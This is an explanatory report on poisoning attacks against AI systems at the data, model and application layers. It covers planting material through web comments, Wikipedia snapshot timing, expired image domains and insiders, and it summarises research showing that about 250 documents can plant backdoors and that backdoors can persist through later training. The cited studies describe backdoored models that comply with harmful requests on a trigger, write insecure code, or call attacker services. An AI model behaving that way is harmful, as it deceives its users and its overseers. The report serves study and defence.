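# Poisoning attacks on AI at the data, model and application layers, and why the harm can surface months or years later

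## What is a poisoning attack, and what are the three layers?

In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately corrupts something an AI system relies on: the data it learns from, the numerical weights set by training, or the documents it looks up when someone asks a question. Some attackers only want the system to perform badly, while others want it to keep working but give wrong answers on one subject, or only when a certain word or image appears. These wrong answers look much like the right ones, so months or years may pass before anyone notices them.

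Poisoning attacks predate chatbots. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known one to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for spotting computer worms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the document as a taxonomy, which sorts attacks on AI and gives each a fixed name.

### From raw text to an answer

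An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares its output with the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with each example, so the final weights reflect the combined effect of all the examples.

Many AI systems in use are what NIST calls predictive, meaning that they take an input such as an X-ray or a bank transfer and output a category or a number. They usually learn from labelled examples, in which a person or another program has attached the right answer to each item. Systems that write text are trained in more stages.

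The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which developers gather text from across the public web and train the model to predict the next word. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, which is too much for anyone to read. Nobody has to label the text because the correct answer is the next word on the page, so whoever writes a page also decides the answers the model is trained to give.

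Pre-training produces a model that can continue almost any text but is not much use as an assistant. The next stage, fine-tuning, uses a far smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, often questions paired with example answers that people have written. Developers also use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to one field, such as law or radiology.

The next stage is training on human feedback. People compare several answers to the same question and mark which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict human preferences, and then adjusts the main model so that its answers score well. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the whole sequence with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Each stage uses different data from different contributors, so each gives an attacker a different way to poison the model.

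After that the developer releases the model, either by publishing the weights for anyone to download or by keeping them and selling access over the internet. Other firms fine-tune it again or connect it to their own software. Three different companies may collect the data, train the model and put their name on the product, and a fault in the original model can turn up in all the products that depend on it.

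Retrieval happens later still, when someone uses the system. A program searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The NIST document gives the example of a financial assistant. When a user asks for a company's quarterly income, the system fetches the published results and the model composes an answer from them. The model's weights do not change. The owner can keep the system up to date by replacing documents instead of retraining the model, but anyone who can alter the documents can also alter the answers.

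### Three aims

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by what the attacker wants, and their three categories recur, under slightly different names, through most of the literature.

The crudest poisoning attacks, called "availability" attacks, aim to make a system so unreliable that people stop using it. In one that researchers described in 2008, the attacker sends spam filled with words from ordinary mail. A filter that trains on those messages learns to treat these words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Damage on this scale is usually easy to see because standard accuracy measures drop sharply.

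A targeted attack changes the result for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. The simplest method is to attach wrong labels to some training examples. If the attacker cannot change the labels, subtler methods alter the examples themselves and keep every label correct, so a person checking the data by eye finds nothing wrong. The target can also be a whole group. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, gives an invented example of a model that screens social media posts for signs of radicalisation. The model works properly for the general population, so its overall accuracy would look fine, but it keeps marking posts from one religious minority as high-risk.

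The remaining aim is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the technique in modern neural networks to a 2017 experiment with road signs. The experimenters digitally added stickers to some training pictures of stop signs and changed those pictures' labels. The model read clean signs correctly but misread signs with the sticker. Later researchers attacked face recognition the same way, with sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

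Targeted errors and backdoors are harder to distinguish in language models. Fendley and colleagues point out that a trigger can be a style of sentence or a topic, not only a strange string of characters, so the bad behaviour might appear whenever somebody asks about a political issue, for example. The attacker then doesn't need to insert anything later, because ordinary users supply the trigger through their questions. Whether to call this a backdoor with a very common trigger or a targeted attack on a subject is largely a matter of taste, and the NIST document classifies an attack that depends on a trigger word as targeted poisoning.

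The distinction between degradation and the two narrower aims matters more in practice, because developers normally test a finished model on clean data held back from training. That test catches a model that has become bad at everything. It is unlikely to catch a model that is wrong about one drug or one surname unless the test data happen to include it. A backdoor has no effect on the results unless the data contain its trigger.

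### Data, weights and prompts

Researchers define "poisoning" differently. Fendley and colleagues found that some use the word only when the attacker supplies bad data and the victim does the training. Others use it when the attacker controls the training and hands over a corrupted model. Fendley and colleagues call the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning, and NIST and Hershkovitz make much the same division. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use "poisoning" only for attacks on the data and class direct tampering with a trained model separately, as "model attacks".

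The difference between data poisoning and model poisoning determines where an investigator has to look. In data poisoning, the harmful examples are in the training set, where somebody could in principle find them. The training set may be clean in model poisoning, because the attacker may have edited the weights directly or changed the training procedure before offering the model for download. Model poisoning can also happen in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on private data and send only their changes to a central server. One dishonest participant can send a harmful change, and the server never receives the data behind it.

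Two other kinds of attack are easy to mistake for poisoning. One is evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and designs an input that it misclassifies. A sticker on a stop sign can be used in either attack. It relies on a backdoor, which is a form of poisoning, if it works because the attacker slipped pictures of it into the training set, and it is evasion if the attacker found a pattern that an unpoisoned model happens to misclassify.

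The other is prompt injection, in which a person slips in an instruction that overrides what the application's designer intended. This works because a chatbot receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. When the injected instruction sits in a single prompt, its effect normally ends with that conversation because the model's weights don't change.

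An attacker can plant a false document in a store that a model retrieves from without changing the training data or the weights. NIST defines poisoning as happening during training, so its taxonomy lists "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection, the branch for attacks that arrive through outside material. That is a consistent way to sort techniques, but persistence matters more to anyone concerned with harm that surfaces late. A planted document can mislead each user whose question brings it up until somebody removes it. By that standard, poisoning includes corrupting data, weights or stored knowledge, but not putting an instruction in a single prompt. Some attacks fit both descriptions, such as a stored document that contains a hidden instruction instead of a false fact.

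### The three-story building

The Institute for National Security Studies, a research institute in Tel Aviv, published Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* in April 2026 as part of a project supported by Israel's National Cyber Directorate and defence ministry. The primer is for officials, who speak of deterrence and assurance, and engineers, who speak of optimisation and benchmarks. Hershkovitz thinks the two groups misunderstand each other and, to give them a common vocabulary, pictures an AI system as a building with three storeys. The bottom storey is data, which covers how information enters the system, who labelled it and where it came from. The middle is the algorithm, meaning the training process and the weights. The top is the application, where output reaches people and affects what they do.

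Hershkovitz's three-layer model draws on several earlier ideas. Military planners divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels, which lets them connect a single action on the ground to a national aim. Software is commonly designed in three tiers, with stored data at the base, processing above it and the part users see on top. The model also draws on studies of cognitive warfare, the attempt to shape how a population interprets events.

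A software tier is a location in a system, whereas a level of war describes how far the consequences of an act extend. Hershkovitz merges the two schemes, so "layer" refers both to where an attack enters and to where its effect appears, which are often different. Hershkovitz writes that attacks that enter at the data layer may show up later as distorted assessments, recommendations or generated answers, which appear at the application layer.

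| What the attacker does | Where the attack enters | What changes | Where people usually meet the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes false pages that end up in a training set | Data layer | The data, and through training the weights | Application layer |
| Offers a model with altered weights for download | Model layer | The weights | Application layer |
| Plants a false document in a company's document store | Application layer | The stored documents | Application layer |

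The last column is the same in every row because people see a wrong answer in the application, whatever its origin. The answer alone seldom shows which of these routes produced it.

The framework has limits as a guide to poisoning. It classifies attacks but is not based on experiments. Hershkovitz concentrates on the data layer, arguing that most poisoning occurs there and that national security discussions have largely overlooked it, and covers tampering with weights only briefly. It is also debatable whether a compromised retrieval channel is a data-layer problem, as Hershkovitz classifies it. This makes sense if "data" means everything the system takes in. But a firm's document store is normally part of the product around the model, and it has a different owner from the training set and a different remedy. Deleting a bad document takes a minute, but undoing a bad influence on the weights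 may require retraining.

Hershkovitz's application layer covers more than poisoning. It includes deepfake campaigns, AI-generated personas and automated propaganda. A deepfake is a fabricated video or recording that works on the people who watch it, and it can succeed without any AI system learning or looking up anything false. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hershkovitz also distinguishes poisoning from deepfakes because the victim of poisoning "may never see the original manipulation." For following a poisoning attack, it is more useful to limit "application layer" to the system around a model, including its document stores and its memory of past conversations, and the people who act on its output.

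A hypothetical case shows how a single false claim could pass through the data, model and application layers. Someone edits a few public web pages about a common medicine to give the wrong dosing advice for patients with weak kidneys. That same week, a crawler, the program that copies web pages for training sets, collects them. Editors soon correct the pages, but the training set keeps the false copies. A developer trains a model on that set, and its weights encode the false advice, while its answers about other medicines remain sound. Another company buys access to the model and builds an assistant for clinics. A doctor asks the assistant to draft a treatment plan for an elderly patient with weak kidneys. The plan is well written and sensible except for one line, which gives the wrong dose. The doctor signs it because the assistant has been reliable until now. The patient gets worse, but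 the error may go unnoticed because elderly patients with weak kidneys sometimes get worse anyway.

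## How does planted material get into training data?

In the dosing example, the false advice got into the training set because a crawler copied the pages before the editors corrected them. The attacker didn't have to break into anything. Hershkovitz makes the more general point that it may be enough to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. Routes into training data range from those open to anyone with a browser to those that require a job at the right company, and the checks along the way vary just as much.

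### Public web pages

To build pre-training data, many developers start with Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web that adds a new crawl about once a month. They run its pages through a series of automatic filters, none of which checks whether a page's claims are true. One program extracts the main text and drops menus and other clutter. Others remove pages in the wrong language, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and near-copies of pages already collected. Some developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores how well written or educational a page looks.

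Anyone can publish a web page, but a single site is a tiny part of the web. Comment sections let an attacker put text on many other people's sites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They searched 181,857 archived pages for comment sections, replaced comments in the saved copies with planted text, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They posted nothing on live sites.

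Their estimate multiplies three probabilities. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time. The filters then kept 5.5% of the pages that remained:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13%, or one page in 750, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). In an earlier experiment, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many through, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that have one, the same figures imply that about one comment in 25 gets through.

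The planted text itself had little effect on whether the filters kept a page. They kept 5.5% of pages with altered comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, and most of the losses came from rules that discard whole pages. Adverts, another way to put text on someone else's site, did not work because Common Crawl saves pages without running the scripts that display them.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed strings of nonsense and repeated commands but left the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims intact. The 0.13% figure may be too high for real attacks, since many sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show. It could also differ with another developer's filters.

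The natural defence is source filtering, which treats text differently depending on where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to flag new text from users. They did not test these proposals, and each has a drawback. Comments and open forums contain a lot of useful discussion, which could be removed or given less weight, and comparing copies requires storing and matching old versions of a very large number of pages.

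### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 a protest project began asking website owners to feed faulty material to AI crawlers. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the project gives owners links they can hide in their pages, which lead to a practically endless stream of bad training data, including code with logic errors. The people behind it write on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies. At the time nobody knew how many site owners would join in, or whether developers could easily filter the material out.

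Some answers came in November from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who collected 2,000 responses from the service for *Anti-AI in the Wild* and had three people check a sample of 322. They found at least one error in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. Most had broken logic, and many also misused real programming functions or stated invented facts. One sample was a fluent news item about a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

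The researchers then rebuilt the filters used for four public training datasets and ran both the Poison Fountain output and similar genuine material through them.

| Filters tested | Share of Poison Fountain output kept | Share of genuine material kept |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% of technical documentation |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 0.3% of technical documentation |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 55.3% of technical documentation |
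| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% of code from GitHub, a code-sharing site |

The code filters kept faulty code nearly as often as ordinary code. The text filters rejected more, but mostly under a rule that most words must contain a letter, which does not detect errors. Real technical documentation breaks that rule even more often than the faulty text does. A developer who relies on the DCLM filters to keep out Poison Fountain will also lose almost all genuine documentation. The filters are also too sensitive to small changes in format. In a test with generated gibberish, changing only the punctuation raised the share that the FineWeb filters kept from 16.4% to 91.9%.

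Uptake of Poison Fountain looks small so far. Zhang and colleagues found 14 pages of its output in Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026, all from the developer's own address. They found no record there of the one site they looked up that someone else had set up to serve the material. The developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit forum, which suggests a small core of active supporters. But AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so the number of copies could be much higher.

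A page in an archive does not necessarily end up in a training set. StarCoder2 takes its code from shared repositories, so Poison Fountain code would reach it only if somebody uploaded it there. The released version of FineWeb ends with crawls from June 2025, before Poison Fountain started. But it does contain at least one page from Nepenthes, an older tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated gibberish, so this kind of material can reach a training set. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on Poison Fountain's output, and its effect on models remains unmeasured.

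Developers can block the addresses that the project's supporters announce, which is easy but misses any site they don't announce. They can also check whether the functions in a piece of code exist and whether the code does what it should, which is slow and laborious at the scale of a training set. Language models did not do this checking well in this study. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three human checkers scored 0.92 with one another, while six language models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts.

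### Periodic snapshots

Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site and offers them complete dated copies instead. Almost anyone can plant material in these copies by editing an article. Volunteer editors guard against this and undo about half of bad edits within five minutes.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could time a malicious edit to enter a Wikipedia snapshot before editors removed it. The program that made the snapshots started on fixed dates and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. From public records of earlier snapshots, the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. If an attacker edits the article just before then, the snapshot keeps the edit permanently, even if an editor undoes it on the live site a few minutes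 later.

Without making any edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have planted text in 6.5% of English articles. They based this on how accurately they could predict when each article would be copied and how long editors had taken to reverse changes over 18 months. They expected a real attacker to manage less, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and in the most vulnerable edition the estimate was 25.3% of articles. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

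One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. Editors took two and a half hours on average to reverse a bad edit, so spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles from an edit made at an arbitrary moment. This takes little effort, but an attacker with several accounts can keep restoring the edit.

The more thorough remedy is for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot for a set period and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time before releasing it. The researchers estimate that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The data would be a day older, which hardly matters for a model that takes months to build. Deciding whose corrections to accept is harder, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good material. Waiting also does little about a subtle error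 that no editor notices, or an article that hardly anyone watches. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the way Wikipedia takes its snapshots.

Patient attackers don't need to time their edits if the edits survive. Hershkovitz reports that material from the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites, has been placed in several language editions of Wikipedia.

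### Third-party datasets

The other weakness that Carlini and colleagues found is in datasets of captioned images. Storing and sharing billions of pictures would take hundreds of terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainers of many of these datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. In 2023, most of these lists included nothing that let users check whether they were getting the pictures the maintainers had seen.

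Website owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and then anyone can buy them. The buyer can put a different picture at an old address, and the dataset will still pair it with the original caption, without any change to the dataset's list. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or the larger COYO-700M would have cost 60 dollars a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 of roughly 400 million images, and earlier experiments had succeeded with a similar proportion. With 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets.

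Older lists were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the early domains had already lapsed.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and counted the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already tried the attack. They found one domain that fitted the pattern in one dataset, which belonged to a speculator showing adverts, and no suspicious domains in LAION-400M.

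The defence is a content hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel of an image gives a different hash. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software recalculates it after downloading and discards any image that doesn't match. After the researchers' warning, maintainers added hashes to six of the datasets, and the most popular downloading tool added an option to check them. But the hashes for LAION-400M are optional, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

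The main drawback of checking hashes is that it rejects harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Carlini and colleagues compared the images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize, crop or recompress their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. Strict checking would have discarded more than 60% of the surviving images to guard against an attack nobody had yet seen. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would save many of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match one.

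Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack worked only where a standard protection, hashes, was missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. The reviewers were right that the work broke no existing defence, but the datasets were still vulnerable without one. Two older collections of faces did come with hashes, but nearly all the programs for downloading the collections ignored them.

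A matching hash only shows that the user has the same file as the maintainer. If the maintainer is dishonest, or someone has taken over their account, the list may be false. A digital signature partly addresses this by letting users confirm who issued a list and that nobody has altered it since. Carlini and colleagues also propose a public log of every version, like the logs kept for website security certificates, so that a maintainer can't quietly give different lists to different users.

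Signing takes almost no computing time, but maintainers have to guard the signing key and issue a new signed version whenever they remove an image for legal or privacy reasons. A signature also doesn't verify the quality of the list, so a maintainer can sign a poisoned one without knowing it.

### Paid labelling

The captions in the image lists came from the web pages, but the labels, example answers and preferences used in fine-tuning and human feedback often come from paid workers. To tamper with this data, an attacker needs an account on a site that offers such work, or a job with a labelling contractor. Hershkovitz lists labelling operations among the places where insiders, criminals and states could all plausibly interfere.

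Developers usually check labels by giving each item to several people and keeping the majority answer. They often mix in questions whose answers they already know. These checks catch careless workers and lone saboteurs, but they are less effective against a group that agrees on its answers in advance, or a worker who labels everything honestly except one subject that the test questions don't cover. Having three people label every item also triples the wage bill.

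Filters made for web text are a poor substitute. Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned examples through theirs, including one with the attack hidden in people's preferences between answers. In every case, the poisoned and clean versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. This is unsurprising, because a poisoned preference can consist of two well-written answers with the wrong one marked as better.

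### User feedback

People who use a chatbot also produce training data through their conversations and ratings, so an attacker needs only an ordinary account to plant material. The important check is the developer's choice of which conversations and ratings to train on, and how soon.

The usual cautionary example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because trolls had got it to post inflammatory and offensive messages. People noticed at once because the messages were public and crude. A campaign to make a chatbot slightly more favourable to one company would be much harder to spot, because many sincere users might give the same ratings.

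Developers can hold feedback for review before using it, as in the waiting period for Wikipedia, and can limit how much any one account's feedback counts. Both measures also slow down honest corrections. Account limits work only as long as opening new accounts is difficult.

### Insiders

Some training data never appears on the web. A hospital may train a model on its own scans and notes, and a bank on transactions that its fraud team has marked as suspicious. The staff who enter these records already have the access needed to plant false ones. Their software typically checks that a date is valid or that a dose falls within an allowed range, so it accepts false entries that look plausible.

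TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, a feature from August 2026, argues that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more attractive targets than the big chatbots because they often depend on narrower datasets and have fewer security checks. It gives no measurements, but the argument is reasonable, because a clerk who enters one in every hundred records has far more influence over a hospital's model than a website owner has over a model trained on the whole web.

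If *The Register*'s source is right about Poison Fountain, some insiders at AI companies want to damage AI models. However, Landymore's report contains no indication that they have tampered with their employers' data.

Defences against outsiders are of little use against an insider. The false record comes from an approved source, and its hash will match because the hash is calculated after the record is added. Carlini and colleagues designed their defences assuming honest maintainers, and acknowledged this as a limitation. An organisation can ask a second person to approve each record, or compare a random sample with the original scans or laboratory results. Both take skilled staff away from other work, and a small sample will probably miss a handful of false records among a million. A log of who entered each record doesn't keep false ones out, but it may help an investigator later.

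## How can a few planted records change a model?

A training set may hold billions of documents, but the effect of a few hundred false records depends largely on how much of the other data covers the same subject. A model with only two weights is enough to show why.

### A model with two weights

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the sum of the errors on all the records. A record's error is the square of the difference between the model's output and the recorded answer. A record can influence a weight only if changing that weight changes the record's error.

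Suppose a model predicts the dose of a medicine with this formula:

y = wx + bz

Here y is the dose and x is the patient's body weight. The feature z is 1 if the patient has a certain rare condition and 0 if not. Training sets the weights w and b. In the genuine records the condition makes no difference to the dose, so b should be 0. The data contain m genuine records of patients with the condition, and an attacker adds k false ones, each with a dose that is too low by d. To keep the algebra short, we assume that the formula fits the genuine records exactly and hold w at the value it would have without the attack.

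Only the records with z = 1 have anything to do with b. Each honest one adds b² to the total error and each planted one adds (b + d)², so the part of the total that depends on b is

k(b + d)² + mb²

At the lowest point of this curve the slope is zero:

2k(b + d) + 2mb = 0

which gives

b = −dk/(k + m)

The table shows the result for 250 planted records, with a dose error of 20 mg as an example.

| Honest records with the condition (m) | Value of b | Model's error for these patients if d is 20 mg |
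|---|---|---|
| 0 | −d | 20 mg too low |
| 250 | −d/2 | 10 mg too low |
| 24,750 | −d/100 | 0.2 mg too low |

The number of patients without the condition does not affect the result. When m is 0 and the data include 10,000 such patients, the planted records make up about 2.4% of the total. With 10 billion, they make up only 0.0000025%, but b is −d in both cases.

A rare trigger corresponds to the first row. Nobody else uses it, so no honest record contradicts the planted ones, and adding more ordinary text doesn't weaken the attack. The number of planted records an attacker needs should therefore stay roughly fixed as the training set grows. A false belief about a well-covered subject corresponds to the last row, where the attacker would need 24,750 planted records just to move b halfway to −d.

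This illustration doesn't prove that neural networks behave the same way. A large model has no separate weight for each feature, so training on unrelated text can disturb what it has learned about a rare feature. It also learns in small steps and rarely reaches the lowest possible error. In the formula, one planted record is enough when m is 0, but a real model must be trained on a pattern many times before its output changes, and only experiments can show how many.

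### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on pre-training assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed fairly safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Half of them got about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, got either half or twice that amount. Under the 20-token rule, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

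The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. They wanted a model that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and produced gibberish after it. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when the words of a text are hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

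The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models and emerged at a similar stage of training, whereas the larger model should have been far harder to poison if the percentage decided the outcome.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned records the model was trained on. But training processes records in batches and adjusts the weights once per batch, and the attack needed more poisoned records when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain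 number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, a requirement that the two-weight formula doesn't capture.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. This time they planted a more dangerous behaviour, training the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For each poisoned record, they included one in which the model refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 records to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

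The pre-training result has limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data, and that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* quotes Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, as writing that it was unclear "how far this trend will hold as we keep scaling up models". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

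### Larger models and subtler behaviour

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 24 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. It found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoning during fine-tuning, and that even a little harmful data had an effect. Larger models generally learn more from each example, including false ones.

Complex behaviour seems to need much more poison than gibberish does. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted a backdoor meant for agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts in the finished model. At 0.01% and below, it did so on at most 1.4%. Some of the models were trained on 40 billion tokens, of which 0.01% is 4 million, nearly ten times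 the number in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The results for 0.01% and below come from single training runs, so they could shift, but they are a reason not to assume that 250 documents can plant any behaviour an attacker likes.

The trigger can be ordinary. In *Poison with Style* (2026), it was a code formatting style. The poisoned models wrote code with security flaws 95% of the time when that style was present, and performed almost normally otherwise. Many programmers use editors that format code automatically, so they would activate the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

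An attacker may not need any records that show the bad behaviour. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes a model that researchers fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the cyborg in the film *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the cyborg in the first film. It had generalised from the good examples and what it already knew of the films. A filter that looks for harmful records would have nothing to remove. The two-weight model has no counterpart to this kind of generalisation.

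False beliefs and biases are different because honest text usually covers the same subject. Graf and colleagues trained models on data with planted comments that favoured one of two named things over the other. Without any poison, their smallest model, with 65 million weights, picked the favoured one 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this figure by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% raised it by 9.5 points, and 0.1% raised it by 18.6 points. A hundred times as much poison had about six times the effect. This fits the idea that planted records compete with honest ones, although the formula would not have predicted those numbers.

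### Does later training remove the effect?

After pre-training, a model goes through fine-tuning and training on human preferences. Many developers now add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. These later stages might remove a backdoor, especially if their data are clean.

Souly and colleagues considered the early evidence inconclusive. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion weights. They found that a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived both fine-tuning and preference training. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues found in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but they had added the backdoors after pre-training.

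Removing a backdoor works best when the training targets the trigger. According to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a press report on the 250-document study, 50 to 100 examples of the model ignoring the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. Similarly, in the two-weight formula, adding 100 honest records that contain the trigger to 250 planted ones only shrinks b to about −0.7d, but adding 2,000 shrinks it to −d/9.

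The report is less convincing when it suggests that simple backdoors might not survive in commercial products because AI companies use millions of examples in safety training. The corrective examples worked because they contained the trigger, and a developer who knows the trigger has already found the backdoor. Millions of ordinary examples without the trigger are like the records with z = 0, although in a real network they do weaken a backdoor somewhat. When Souly and colleagues kept training Pythia on clean text, its language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

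Biases without a special trigger may fade more easily. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, about 40% of the planted preference survived fine-tuning in the smallest model, but less than 15% survived in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning data change how a model answers all kinds of questions, so they can affect a general preference in ways they can't affect a response to a string nobody uses. The weaker bias left in the larger models is also encouraging, though even these were tiny by commercial standards.

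Later training can make a backdoor more effective. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that the 0.1% attack worked on only 0.2% of prompts right after pre-training, but on 22.5% after clean fine-tuning, 24.2% after preference training and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. This is probably because a model can't carry out tasks as an agent, including the attacker's, until later training teaches it how. A developer who tested the model only after pre-training could have missed the backdoor.

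Clean training can also repair damage that might have revealed the attack. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents through fine-tuning, and the agents became worse at ordinary tasks. A short period of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost performance but left the backdoor essentially as strong as before.

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, showed that reinforcement learning can make a backdoor much stronger, even when the developer's data, scoring and procedure at that stage are all clean. They used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside service that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models consulted it at most 0.2% of the time, which a tester would easily miss. But the service could always return the right answer,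 so the rare attempts that used it scored well during reinforcement learning, and training reinforced the behavior. The rate rose to 40–98% on the kinds of input used in training and 13–30% on other inputs.

The service's answers could also plant lasting biases, such as a preference for a brand, which remained even when the finished model no longer consulted the service. The attack only works if the model can reach the attacker's service during training, so a developer can block it by closing off outside connections.

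Attackers can also design a backdoor to last. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) links a backdoor's survival through fine-tuning to how strong it is at the start and how little it is disturbed by the adjustments that reduce error on clean data. The experimenters made a backdoor survive better by training it with both factors in mind before releasing the model. It is an open question whether longer or more varied clean training would eventually remove such backdoors.

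### Changing the weights directly

In *PoisonGPT*, an early demonstration of model poisoning, Huynh and Hardouin edited the open model GPT-J-6B to spread a piece of misinformation while performing as before on other tasks. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

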